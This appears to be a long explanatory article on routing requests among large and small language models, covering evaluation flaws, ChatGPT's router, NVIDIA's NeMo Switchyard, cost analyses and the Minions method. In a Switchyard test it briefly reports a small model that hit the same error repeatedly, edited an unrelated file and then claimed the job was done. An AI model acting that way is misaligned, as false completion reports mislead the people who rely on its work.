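Training or testing a router requires knowing which models answered each question correctly, which is harder to establish than it sounds. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) ran four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on 51,689 questions. A judge model marked all four answers wrong on 17% of the questions. If these questions really are unsolvable for all four models, a router should send them to the cheapest one, since a larger model would cost more and still fail.

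Garg and Sagtani trace much of this share to three faults in the evaluation. First, the judge sometimes marked down correct answers and rewarded wrong ones that were well written. Second, length limits cut off 65% of answers on MMLU and 57% on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, often before the model had stated its choice. Third, some models answered in words when the test expected a letter. Whether a question counts as unsolvable also depends on which models are available. DeepSeek-V3 solved 47% of the MMLU questions and 36% of the MedQA questions in a sample of questions that all four Gemma models had failed to solve.

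For the two tests with known answers, Garg and Sagtani compared the judge's verdicts with the correct letters:

| Test | "Unsolvable", by judge | "Unsolvable", by correct letter | Largest model's lead over smallest, by judge | Same lead, by correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 20.5% | 17.9% | 15.9 points | 28.9 points |
| MedQA | 3.0% | 16.7% | 50.7 points | 40.4 points |

The abstract claims that better grading consistently lowers the unsolvable share, but on MedQA that share rose more than fivefold. The comparison is also rough, because the letter-based shares count every question the largest model missed, even if a smaller one got it right. The table does show that a judge can overstate or understate the benefit of a larger model by ten points or more. On MMLU, the judge understated it by almost half.

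This makes some claimed savings from routing less certain. RouteLLM's best result came from MT Bench, where a model graded the answers, and its savings were much smaller on the two tests with known answers. Faulty grading may not be the reason, because MT Bench is also the test most similar to the Arena questions. R2-Router's training ratings also came from a judge model, but it kept its lead when a different judge graded the test and on *RouterArena*, which uses known answers.

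Garg and Sagtani also trained three routers on 12,000 general instructions. The judge rated the smallest model the right choice in 79.3% of the test cases. All three routers learned to pick it almost every time, so they were about 79.3% accurate and recovered practically none of the performance gap. A router trained on random numbers instead of the questions did equally well. On MedQA, always choosing the smallest model gave about 39% correct answers, compared with 83% for the largest. When Garg and Sagtani gave the rarer cases more weight in training, the router began to use the larger models, but its choices were right only 42% of the time.

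### When a router goes stale

A router's training data covers the models that were available when it was collected. Johnson and Lee estimate that new releases make a good routing set-up suboptimal within months. *RouterArena* shows how expensive relying on older models can become. The routers KNN and MLP chose among models from 2023, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2. MLP cost 32 times as much as MIRT-BERT and was less accurate. On a set of 100 questions about long documents, KNN cost $300 per 1,000 questions and got 69% right, while GPT-5 cost $46 and got 71%.

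What a router learns about which questions are hard seems to stay useful for longer. Ong and colleagues replaced GPT-4 and Mixtral with Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, and then with two sizes of Llama 3.1, without retraining the routers. To recover half the gap between the models, the best router had to send 23% of calls to the strong model with the Claude pair and 21% with the Llama pair, again less than half as many as the random mix. But they tried a range of thresholds for each new pair. An operator who swaps the models and keeps the old threshold may get a very different balance of cost and quality.

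Xue and colleagues say that adding Gemini 3 Pro Preview to R2-Router costs under $50 for sample answers and takes about half an hour of training. They recommend making new estimates when a model changes or the questions shift substantially.

A price change can make a router's choices wrong even if the models and the mail stay the same. If each error costs $2, the support desk's large model is worth using whenever it is at least 0.95 percentage points less likely to be wrong than the small model. Once prompt caching lowers the price of the large model's reply to $0.0105, the required gap falls to about 0.5 points, and more of the mail should go to the large model. R2-Router has a separate term for cost, so its operator can enter the new price, while RouteLLM needs someone to work out a new threshold.

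The desk could check for staleness by sending 1,000 randomly chosen requests a month to both models and having someone compare the replies. The extra calls would cost at most $20, though the reading would cost far more. The sample would also show how well a random mix performs on current mail. It would probably be large enough to detect a shift of several percentage points, but not a shift of half a point, which is enough to change where a request should go when each error costs $2.

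## ChatGPT's automatic router from August 2025 to 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in its chatbot, ChatGPT, in August 2025, it added a router that picked a model for each message. OpenAI paid for the computing, but wrong answers mainly affected the user. A support desk that runs its own router pays for the models and is also harmed by wrong answers.

### How the router chose

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the launch, describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router took account of the conversation's type and complexity, whether the answer would need tools, and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this".

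OpenAI kept training the router on data from actual use, including when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and the measured correctness of answers. The first two signals, like the human votes used to train RouteLLM, probably miss wrong answers that users believe. A user who switches to the reasoning model gives the router a useful correction, but only after noticing that an answer is poor.

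The choice of model made a moderate difference on factual questions. Without web access, the reasoning model got 55% right and 40% wrong on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while the fast model got 46% right and 47% wrong. ChatGPT can normally search the web, which may narrow the gap. Once a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over. The mini reasoning model got only 22% right. It gave fewer wrong answers (26%) because it declined to answer about half of the questions.

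### The launch and the return of the menu

Before GPT-5, users picked a model from a menu that had grown long and confusing, which the router was supposed to make unnecessary. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said, "We hate the model picker as much as you do," according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

Many users hated that GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, an older model with a loyal following, without warning. Regular users complained that GPT-5 had less personality. The news site The Decoder reported that some users found the routing opaque and unreliable, and suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models.

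Part of the trouble was a fault in the router. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed the fault, and that the company also raised usage limits and brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has studied routing, told the magazine he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, though he couldn't confirm it. Anand Chowdhary, a user who co-founded an AI sales company, said it felt "like magic" when routing worked and "broken" when it didn't.

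OpenAI then let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, so they could override the router. It also added a label showing which model had written an answer, though users had to hover over the "Regenerate" button to see it.

### Sensitive conversations

OpenAI also used the router for safety. Until October 2025, it sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. A wrong answer in these cases could do so much harm that the model's price hardly matters, and there is good reason to override the user's choice.

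OpenAI announced the end of this arrangement in the 3 October 2025 entry of its *ChatGPT release notes*. It had updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, and now considered it as good as the reasoning model on such conversations. The router would therefore send them to GPT-5 Instant, which answers sooner. This applied even if the user had selected a different non-reasoning model, so someone who had chosen GPT-4o could get part of a conversation from GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The entry includes no figures to support the claim that the two models performed equally well.

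### Free users lose automatic reasoning

On 11 December 2025, four months after the launch, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for people on the Free plan and Go, a cheap subscription. Their messages went to GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers, who pay more, kept the router.

WIRED reported the rollback, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises the story. Shortly after the launch, Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. An unnamed source said the router also reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that Free and Go users preferred the standard chat, and that it might bring the router back for them once the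 technology improved.

Altman's figures are the stronger evidence because he runs the company and gave them publicly. But they come from the first weeks, when GPT-5 was new and OpenAI was raising its usage limits, so the router may not explain the whole increase. The reported drop in daily users comes from one anonymous source, and The Decoder gives no figure for it.

ChatGPT stopped sending distressed users to reasoning models in October, according to OpenAI's release notes, though The Decoder and Gizmodo both reported this as part of the December change. Plus and Pro subscribers lost this protection as well. In December, Free and Go users lost automatic routing to reasoning models for ordinary hard questions. Fewer than 1% of free users had been using reasoning before the router arrived, so most of those who gained it through the router probably stopped using it.

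### Why the router raised costs

Routing saves money mostly by moving easy work off an expensive model. ChatGPT's free users were already on a cheap model, so the router could only have saved money by sending some of their questions to an even cheaper one. Instead, it sent more of them to the reasoning model.

OpenAI doesn't publish what a message costs it, but the support desk's prices illustrate the effect. With $0.001 for a small-model call and $0.02 for a large-model call, 100,000 requests would cost:

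| Starting point | Large-model share before and after routing | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly small model, as for free users | 1% → 7% | $119 | $233 |
| Mostly small model, as for Plus subscribers | 7% → 24% | $233 | $556 |
| Large model for everything, as at the support desk | 100% → 7% | $2,000 | $233 |

The first and third rows end with the same mix of models and the same bill, but routing nearly doubles the cost in one case and cuts it by 88% in the other. The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that Altman's percentages are shares of messages and that OpenAI's models differ twentyfold in cost.

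More reasoning might still have been worth the money to OpenAI if it kept people using ChatGPT or persuaded them to subscribe, but if WIRED's source was right, it made people use ChatGPT less.

### How switching works in late 2026

During 2026, OpenAI withdrew the router from most paying users too. In March, it replaced the Auto option in the main menu with a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking". On 14 September, it ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for safety. OpenAI gave no reason in the release note.

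In August, Free and Go users moved to GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family. In exchange, they got unlimited text chats and a Think button for harder questions. The Decoder pointed out that the button makes Luna reason for longer but does not call a stronger model. According to OpenAI's release notes for 7 October, these users are moving to GPT-6 Luna, but the help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

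The rules now differ by plan. Those for companies and universities come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*:

| Plan | Automatic switching |
|---|---|
| Free and Go | None for hard questions. Users can press Think to make Luna reason for longer. |
| Plus and Pro | None for hard questions. ChatGPT can still switch for safety, according to the September release note. |
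| Business | Instant can add reasoning by itself. A setting called "Higher intelligence" controls this. |
| Enterprise and Edu | None for hard questions, except in workspaces set up for specialised medical routing. Older models may still switch for safety or for personal finance features. |

In August 2025, writing "think hard about this" was one way to get the reasoning model. In October 2026, OpenAI told Plus and Pro users on a help page that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would not change the thinking level, and that ChatGPT could still switch for safety. OpenAI has since removed both statements, and it is unclear whether the rules have changed or only the text.

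ChatGPT has continued to switch users automatically to another model when they reach a usage limit. Subscribers on the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance are moved to GPT-5.6 Thinking at the Medium setting. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini solely as a fallback for users who had reached a limit. Users could not select it from the menu.

OpenAI planned from the start to merge the fast model, the reasoning model and the router into a single model. It has partly done so for paying users. GPT-6 Sol now handles every setting from Instant to Extra High, so moving the slider up gives users more reasoning from the same model. But on most plans, users have to decide when a question needs more reasoning, which the router was supposed to do for them.

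### When the seller chooses the model

The total-cost formula shows where the interests of OpenAI and its users diverge. Suppose a reasoning model costs 1.9 cents more per message and gives two fewer wrong answers per hundred. If a wrong answer costs the user $2, the extra reasoning saves the user an average of 4 cents per message, so the router should use it. But on a free plan or a flat subscription, OpenAI pays the 1.9 cents and the user gets the savings. OpenAI loses money from a wrong answer only if the user notices it and then leaves or decides not to subscribe.

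Users notice a long wait much more easily than a subtle mistake, so a company that judges its product by daily use may favour the fast model even if it ignores computing costs. Advertising could strengthen this tendency. OpenAI began testing ads for Free and Go users in the United States in February 2026 and later expanded them to other countries. If more chats mean more chances to show ads, OpenAI will probably earn more from many quick answers than from a few slow ones.

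There is little evidence for some users' suspicion that OpenAI built the router to save money. Altman's figures show that reasoning use increased. In *RouterArena*, GPT-5's router cost many times as much per question as Microsoft's, though it was also more accurate.

Cost is a more plausible motive for removing the router. Gizmodo called the December change a cost-saving measure, but this was its own inference, and OpenAI had not answered its questions by publication. The aim stated in OpenAI's release note, "to maximize choice", is hard to accept because free users could already select Thinking by hand, and the change only removed the automatic option. OpenAI could have let them turn automatic switching on or off, as it later did for Plus and Pro subscribers. Its explanation to WIRED, that free users preferred the standard chat, is more convincing and fits the reported drop in daily use.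 Both motives may have played a part, since the fast model was also cheaper.

A seller that charges by the token can have the opposite incentive, because it earns more when a router picks the expensive model. ChatGPT Business has a mild version of this problem, since automatic reasoning may use up a customer's reasoning allowance even while Instant is selected. Some Enterprise customers pay by the token, so they benefit from Instant no longer adding reasoning automatically in most workspaces.

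A company that runs its own router avoids much of this conflict because it can measure both costs and set the threshold itself. An independent seller's router may also help if the seller earns nothing extra from particular models.

### Checking which model answered

Users have to trust OpenAI that ChatGPT's label and its answer to "Which model are you?" are accurate. Even if they are, they can miss a change that affects the answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking's Standard and Light settings because users seemed to prefer faster responses. It also reduced the Extended setting by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February, so for 25 days people who had asked for long reasoning got less of it, though the model's name stayed the same.

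A customer can look for a substitution by asking questions with known answers and counting the mistakes. Suppose that the promised model gets 98% of them right and a cheaper one gets 90%. The number of questions needed depends on how often the seller uses the cheaper model:

| Requests secretly sent to the cheaper model | Test questions needed |
|---|---|
| All | about 40 |
| 30% | about 300 |
| 10% | more than 2,000 |

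With these numbers, the customer has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the substitution, with about a 5% risk of a false alarm. This assumes that the customer already knows the promised model's true accuracy, which takes a lot of testing to measure. Substituting the model on one request in ten lowers accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, so an occasional substitution is very hard to detect this way. A seller that recognised the test questions could also send all of them to the better model.

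A clear result can show that the service has changed, but it would not prove that the seller had swapped the model. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 and again on 24 June without changing its name, and either update could have altered the scores. A cut in thinking time could also alter them. The customer would have to ask the seller what had changed, and the test can't show which model wrote any particular answer.

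OpenAI may not allow customers to run thousands of test questions through ChatGPT itself. Its rules for Business customers, for example, prohibit extracting data automatically. Testing is more practical through the API, which lets a company's own software call a model. OpenAI sold the GPT-5 reasoning models there by name, without the router. A support desk using the API still has to trust OpenAI to run the model it ordered, but it can repeat the same test every month and keep the results.

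## NeMo Switchyard and switching models in the middle of a task

The routers described so far choose a model once, when a message arrives. This works poorly for an agent, which may call a model many times before it finishes. Suppose the support desk gives the disputed refund to an agent. The agent looks up the order, reads the four earlier emails, checks which parcel came back to the warehouse, works out what went wrong and writes the reply. The first three steps are about as easy as the parcel lookup, but the last two probably need the large model. If the desk can choose only once, it must either pay for the large model at every step or use the small model for the last two steps as well.

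### Choosing again at every turn

A turn is one call to a model, together with any tool use that follows from it. *MTRouter* (2026) argues for choosing a model at each turn, because most turns don't need a large model but a cheap one can fail badly at a critical moment. The main difficulty, according to the paper, is that a poor choice may spoil the result dozens of steps later.

The latest message can be misleading when read alone. *Auto-Router*, Khalil's post for the routing-software company LiteLLM, describes a cheap model that calls the same tool with the same arguments three times. The next message may just be "can you try a different approach?" A router that reads only this message rates it as simple and sends it back to the failing model.

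Switching also costs money, because the new model has no cached copy of the conversation. Once a case runs past 100,000 tokens, a first read by Haiku 5.5 costs more than a cached read by Opus 5.5. *TurnCost* (2026) raises this objection to step-by-step routing in general and criticises several routing papers, including MTRouter's, for leaving the cache out of their cost figures. To account for this, *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) tracks how much of the conversation each model can reuse, even if the model was last called several turns earlier.

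In at least one test, losing the cache did not cancel the benefit of switching models. *Switchcraft* (2026), which routes agents' tool calls, replayed conversations with a separate cache for each model. Keeping the current model while the router expected it to succeed cost 7.3% more than choosing a model again at every turn, with similar accuracy. Choosing only at the first turn cost 19% less but lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points.

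### Switchyard's four routers

NeMo Switchyard is an open-source program from NVIDIA that sits between an agent and a set of models. The agent sends every call to Switchyard as if it were a single model. Switchyard picks a real one, translates the request into the format that model's seller uses, and records the choice. NVIDIA describes four routers for making it:

| Router | Basis for the choice | Extra model call | Direction |
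|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A judge model's view of how hard the request is | Yes, but it can stop after one confident verdict | Up or down, then usually fixed |
| Stage | Results of the agent's recent tool calls | None by default | Up and down |
| Escalation | A judge model's view of how the task is going | Yes, until the task moves up | Up only |
| Prefill | Internal state of a model that has read the request | One reading pass, with no text written | Any model in the set |

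The classifier in version 0.2.0, released in August 2026, uses a judge model to estimate how likely the small model is to complete the task, then compares the estimate with a threshold. Morishige (2026), in *I tried NeMo Switchyard v0.2.0 reborn in Rust*, set the threshold at 0.75 for kinds of work the small model handles well and as high as 0.95 for unfamiliar ones. The classifier still sent all 14 of his hard competitive-programming problems to the small model. He thinks they looked solvable because they came with exact specifications and tests. Morishige works at Classmethod, a Japanese company that is one of NVIDIA's Switchyard partners.

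The stage router looks for signs of trouble in the tool results instead of using a judge. According to NVIDIA's *Stage-Router Routing*, errors, long activity without reading or writing files, and long exploration without output all count towards the large model, while a steady run of edits counts towards the small one. The router combines these signals into a confidence between 0 and 1. One full signal gives about 0.46, just under the recommended threshold of 0.5, so changing the model normally takes a second signal, though a critical error is enough by itself. This makes sense for coding, where failed tests show up clearly in the tool results, but a plain email conversation has no tool results to read.

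The prefill router comes from *LLM Router* (Varshney, Surla and colleagues, 2026). An open-weight model reads the request, and a small network uses that model's internal state to predict which models would answer correctly. IntroLM works similarly but predicts only whether the model reading the request will succeed, while the prefill router also makes predictions for closed models such as Claude. The prefill router closed 45.58% of the accuracy gap between the best single model and a hypothetical "oracle" router that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. It cost 74.31% less than sending every request to the most expensive model, which is not necessarily the most accurate.

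*I looked into how the prefill router in NVIDIA NeMo Switchyard works* (Morishige, 2026) reports that the released version of Switchyard did not include the prefill router in August 2026. Morishige built several versions of the router and compared them with his judge model. Of 14 problems that the small model had failed twice but the large model had solved, the judge sent 5 to the large model and the prefill routers sent 10 to 12. On 47 everyday requests, however, the prefill routers chose correctly 31 to 38 times, against 44 for the judge. Always choosing the large model would have been correct 31 times.

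### Two strikes and a one-way switch

The escalation router starts every task on the small model and waits for evidence that it is struggling. With the two-strike rule, it works as follows:

1. The small model takes a turn.
2. A judge model reads the recent conversation and decides whether the task is in trouble.
3. After one bad verdict, the small model carries on. A good verdict on the next turn clears the strike.
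4. After two bad verdicts in a row, the large model takes over for the rest of the task, and the judge stops.

In the refund case, the small model might try to refund the second parcel using the first parcel's order number and get an error. If it repeats the mistake, the judge would probably issue a second strike, and the large model would continue the task with the full history in its context.

Morishige tested the rule on a coding conversation in which the small model hit the same error four times, edited an unrelated file and then reported the job as done. The large model took over on the second turn. In conversations where tests kept failing but the fixes were relevant, the judge never switched to the large model. When a switch happens, Switchyard discards the small model's answer for that turn, so the operator pays for both models' answers. Switchyard must also hold back each answer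 until the judge has checked it, which makes the screen appear frozen during long replies.

The judge sees only part of the task. NVIDIA's *Escalation-Router Routing*, which documents the earlier version 0.1, gives a default of 14 recent messages, each cut to 300 characters. With that view, it could miss a problem far down a long order record, or a cycle of mistakes that takes more than 14 messages to repeat. It may also miss a wrong refund that goes through without an error, because the task appears to be going well.

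If the judge fails or takes too long, the escalation router stays with the small model. The classifier instead uses the large model, which NVIDIA's *LLM Classifier Routing* gives as its default. An outage at the judge's supplier would therefore lower quality under the escalation router and raise the bill under the classifier, and a desk may not notice either for some time.

Version 0.1 recognises a conversation by its instructions and the customer's first message. If two customers open with exactly the same words and the first has been switched to the large model, the second could start on the large model for no reason. More seriously, version 0.1 by default keeps the record of the switch in one server process, so a conversation that moves to another process returns to the small model without warning.

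With Switchyard, the large model also inherits the small model's work, including any mistakes. *SWE-Router* (2026), a router for programming tasks, makes the large model start again from the original request, because a model that continues from another model's reasoning tends to repeat the other model's errors. Starting again wastes the money spent on the small model's turns. It is also harder at a support desk, where the small model may already have issued a refund.

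*TACIT-Switch* (2026) uses records of past tasks to learn when to switch models, so it needs no judge when it runs. In a simulation, it succeeded 7.4 to 11.1 percentage points more often than methods of similar cost that choose a model for each task or step, or switch after a fixed number of turns.

### LangChain's test

LangChain, which makes software for building agents and is another NVIDIA partner, tested the two-strike rule in August 2026. *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?* (Tangedipalli and Singh, 2026) reports the results. The 145 tasks averaged 6.3 model calls each and included customer support, incident investigation and office workflows. The small model was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the large one was Claude Opus 4.8, and the judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

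| Arrangement | Accuracy | Cost per run of 145 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus alone | 86.0% | $11.45 |
| Routed pair | 80.0% | $3.00 |
| Nemotron alone | 77.7% | $0.72 |

Switching models cut the bill by 74% and lowered accuracy by six points. Opus handled only 7% of the calls but accounted for 68.4% of the spending. The judge accounted for another 21.2%, or about $0.64 a run. Per turn it checked, the judge cost roughly twice as much as Nemotron cost to do the work, partly because the judge gets no benefit from prompt caching.

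Routing compares less favorably with Nemotron alone. It cost about four times as much and scored 2.3 points higher, but individual runs vary by about 2.7 points. Tangedipalli and Singh say they cannot claim that routing beat Nemotron. They still see a case for routing because an operator doesn't know in advance which tasks are hard. However, a router is useful only if it identifies those tasks. Opus alone scored 8.3 points higher than Nemotron, and routing recovered little more than a quarter of that difference.

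A random mix of the two models gives a fairer baseline, as it did for RouteLLM. Tangedipalli and Singh do not calculate one, but their figures are enough to do so. To match the router's 80.0%, a random mix would have to send about 28% of tasks to Opus and the rest to Nemotron, at about $3.69 a run. The router cost 19% less. A random mix costing $3.00 would score about 79.5%, half a point below the router, a difference well within the variation between runs.

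The total-cost formula shows when each arrangement would be the cheapest choice. These thresholds also follow from LangChain's figures and do not appear in the post:

| Loss per failed task | Cheapest arrangement overall |
|---|---|
| Under $0.68 | Nemotron alone |
| $0.68 to $0.97 | Routed pair |
| Over $0.97 | Opus alone |

At the support desk's $2 per error, Opus alone is the best of the three, even though it costs almost four times as much to run as the routed pair. The range of error costs in which routing wins disappears if routing's true advantage over Nemotron is less than about 1.8 points.

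LangChain's suite may be too easy to show what routing can do. Tangedipalli and Singh warn that it is saturated, since a small model and a very expensive one score only eight points apart. On harder tasks, the judge would have more failures to catch.

### The minimum-offload formula

Tangedipalli and Singh offer a formula for deciding whether routing is worth trying at all:

> minimum share of turns for the small model = judge cost / (large-model cost − small-model cost)

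This rule is close to the break-even rule for a cascade, except that the operator doesn't pay for the small model on turns that go to the large one. Here the break-even share is $0.64 / ($11.45 − $0.72), or about 6%. Nemotron handled 93%, far more than routing needed to break even. If the large model had cost only $1.30 a run, the break-even share would have been 110%, so no router could have saved money with that judge.

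If 93% of the work in LangChain's run is charged at Nemotron's price and 7% at Opus's, the formula gives a total of about $2.10 including the judge, but the run actually cost $3.00.

Most of the difference comes from the price of the escalated calls. If agents made 6.3 calls per task in every arrangement, Opus cost an average of $0.0125 per call when it ran alone. An escalated call cost $0.0324, about 2.6 times as much. Escalated calls may cost more because a task reaches Opus only after its history has grown long, or because Opus has none of this history in its cache and must first read it at full price. LangChain does not report which of these mattered, or whether the harder tasks also made Opus write more.

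This raises the share of calls Nemotron must handle to break even from 6% to about 64%, because at $0.0324 per escalated call, the saving would be gone once Opus handled about 36%. The higher threshold is probably too strict, since a router that escalated more often would also escalate shorter, cheaper tasks. Nemotron's 93% share is above both thresholds, but a pair of models closer in price might pass LangChain's test and still lose money.

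The formula also leaves out wrong answers and waiting time, although the judge adds about 0.7 seconds to a turn. Most seriously, it compares routing only with using the large model alone, whereas the more important comparison in LangChain's test was with using the small model alone.

### A bill that depends on the judge

LangChain ran the routed pair five times on the same tasks with the same settings. Opus handled between 4.1% and 9.1% of the calls, and the bill ranged from $2.16 to $3.61. With Opus alone, the bill varied by 1.5%. Tangedipalli and Singh advise planning for the top of the range. The bill should vary proportionally less for a desk with thousands of tasks a month, because a few extra escalations matter less in a larger total.

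A change in the judge would not average out in this way. When Morishige replaced an earlier classifier's judge with a minor update of the same model, the classifier went from sending 39 of 50 conversations to the small model to sending 1. There were no error messages, and the judge's stated confidence stayed high. The same shift at the support desk would raise computing costs from about $520 a month to $1,960, excluding the cost of the judge.

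A change of judge can also help. In another Classmethod post, *Automatically routing Slack agent requests with NeMo Switchyard*, Shimada (2026) describes an agent that sent one request in ten to the small model. The share rose to six in ten after Shimada switched to a judge with extra training. A desk would have to check whether those extra requests were really easy. In either case, someone has to watch the split between the models every week or so, as Morishige does with Switchyard's logs.

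### Results on coding tasks

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried the stage router on harder work. NVIDIA reports that a pair of models, Opus 5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, scored 50.6% on FrontierCode Main at an average of $3.11 per task. The pair scored 2.8 percentage points lower than Opus 5 alone and cost about 28% less, which implies that Opus 5 scored about 53.4% at roughly $4.32 per task.

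This is probably better evidence for routing than LangChain's result, even though the saving is smaller. Sending tasks to Kimi at random could have matched that 28% saving and 50.6% score only if Kimi alone scored at least 43%. Kimi K2.7 seems to have no published score on FrontierCode Main. It scored 39.5% on a different selection, FrontierCode Extended, according to Cognition's *Kimi K2.7 and GLM 5.2 Now Available in Devin Desktop and CLI* (2026). Extended appears to be easier, since Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on it and 34.3% on Main in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, so Kimi alone would probably have scored well below 43% on Main.

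The result also holds up better when mistakes are expensive. If the score is treated as the share of tasks that succeed, Opus 5 alone becomes the better choice only when a failure costs more than about $43, compared with $0.97 in LangChain's test. The $43 figure is rough because FrontierCode gives partial credit for quality. A failed coding task could easily cost more than that if a programmer has to spend an hour on it. Cognition designed the benchmark, and NVIDIA published the result but didn't state how much it varied between runs.

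Other partners' savings differ widely. NVIDIA lists a 58% cost reduction at the finance-software company Ramp and 27% at Classmethod. Morishige's small test at Classmethod cut costs by 98% with the classifier, but the small model could do every task perfectly, and the router never called the large one. The escalation router also got everything right, but it cost almost three times as much as using the small model alone. The 27% from Classmethod's internal use is a better guide to what an ordinary office might save.

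Using more than two models may add little. Patience (2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum, points out in *Who Decides Which Model Runs?* that in NVIDIA's internal benchmark, adding Nemotron to Opus 4.8 lowered the cost from about $180 to $95, and adding two more open models lowered it to about $72. He recommends starting with two models. He also notes that a cost-conscious company would not have been using Opus for every step in the first place.

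Cheap models have meanwhile improved enough to compete with routed pairs. A coding leaderboard from Kotlin (2026), the website of the programming language, had these results in November 2026:

| Agent and model | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 75.3% | $0.84 |
| Junie with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna | 69.7% | $0.35 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 68.0% | $0.22 |
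| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.7% | $0.08 |

Junie's results do not show how well Switchyard works, and the entries in the table differ in their agents as well as their models. Still, Junie's two models scored only two points higher than DeepSeek and cost over four times as much. Randomly sending about 26% of tasks to the first agent in the table and the rest to the last would match Junie's score for about $0.28.

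### Routing as a business

Companies are paying a great deal for control of this layer. In August 2026, the payments company Stripe confirmed that it was buying OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one account. Stripe did not disclose the price, but The New York Times put it at $7.5 billion and Axios at more than $8 billion, according to *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026). OpenRouter had reportedly been valued at $1.3 billion months earlier, and in May it claimed that 8 million developers used it, according to Mint's *Stripe Clinches Over $7 Billion Deal to Buy AI Firm OpenRouter*.

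Stripe announced on 10 November that it had completed its purchase of OpenRouter, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026). Stripe expects the cost of running models to become the largest operating expense at knowledge-intensive companies. It plans to combine its billing systems with OpenRouter's model selection so that a company can compare what a task earns with what it costs. For a support desk, the comparison would be useful mainly if it also included the cost of mistakes.

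Snowflake, which stores and analyses business data, is selling routing too. In August it announced automatic model selection for its Cortex AI Gateway. Business Today reports that the feature chooses only among models that a customer's administrators have approved and shows which one handled each request. A Snowflake vice president told the outlet that companies should test models on their own tasks instead of relying only on benchmarks.

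Estimates of the savings mostly come from sellers. PYMNTS's *Everyone Wants to Own AI’s New Toll Road* cites the software vendor Mindstudio's estimate that routing cuts a company's AI bill by 30% to 50%, and by up to 85% for some workloads. This is much weaker evidence than a survey of companies' bills before and after routing would be. Patience suggests that each company first measure what share of its calls need a large model. He puts the typical share at 10% to 20% for agents whose operators track this well, and considers routing worthwhile at that level.

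NVIDIA gives Switchyard away, but it stands to gain when the software sends work to small open models. Companies can run those models on their own NVIDIA machines, while calls to a large closed model may run on chips from Google or Amazon. Patience therefore considers the router more important to NVIDIA than the small model announced with it. TechRadar's *Nvidia wants to stop AI costs skyrocketing with its new software router* adds that people have historically used more AI when it became cheaper, which also helps a chip seller.

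The conflict of interest is milder than in ChatGPT, where OpenAI both chooses the model and pays to run it. A Switchyard operator picks the models, can read the code and can change the thresholds. Patience expects any favouritism to appear in the default settings and examples, since many users will copy them. The example in NVIDIA's escalation guide uses models from Google, Moonshot AI and Anthropic, and none from NVIDIA.

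OpenRouter's chief executive, Alex Atallah, says developers need "a neutral layer" across all models, according to The Indian Express' *Stripe to buy OpenRouter*. Stripe doesn't sell a large model of its own, which makes the claim more believable than it would be from OpenAI or Google. However, a routing service that takes a percentage of its customers' spending earns less each time it sends their work to a cheaper model.

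## Minions and Anthropic's advisor tool, two ways to divide one task

Switchyard hands a task from one model to another. Two models can also share a task from start to finish, with one directing. In the disputed-refund case, the large model could identify the information it needs and have small models search the emails and the order record for it. Or the small model could handle the case and consult the large one when it gets stuck.

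The weakness of having a large model direct the work is that it has to divide up material it hasn't read, since reading everything would be expensive. If a small model directs instead, it may not detect when it needs the large model's help.

### A chat about a document

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) tested the first arrangement on questions about financial reports, patient records and scientific papers. The large model, GPT-4o, ran in the cloud, while the small model ran on the user's machine.

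The simplest version, Minion, is a chat between a large model and a small one. Both models get the question, but only the small one gets the document. The large model asks about the document and the small one replies, until the large one gives a final answer. Because the large model, GPT-4o, read only the messages, using it cost about a thirtieth as much as having it read the whole document.

With Llama 8B (8 billion parameters) as the small model, the chat got 63.0% of the questions right, compared with 72.4% for GPT-4o alone and 44.4% for Llama alone. The paper's headline figure of 87% is the chat's accuracy divided by GPT-4o's. By RouteLLM's measure, the chat recovered only 66% of the gap between the two models. On scientific papers it scored 45.0%, below the 53.8% Llama scored alone.

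Narayan and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give complicated instructions about long stretches of text. In separate tests with a 3B model, splitting a multi-part instruction into separate requests raised the score by 56 points. Lengthening the text from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000 lowered the score by 13%.

### Small questions about small pieces

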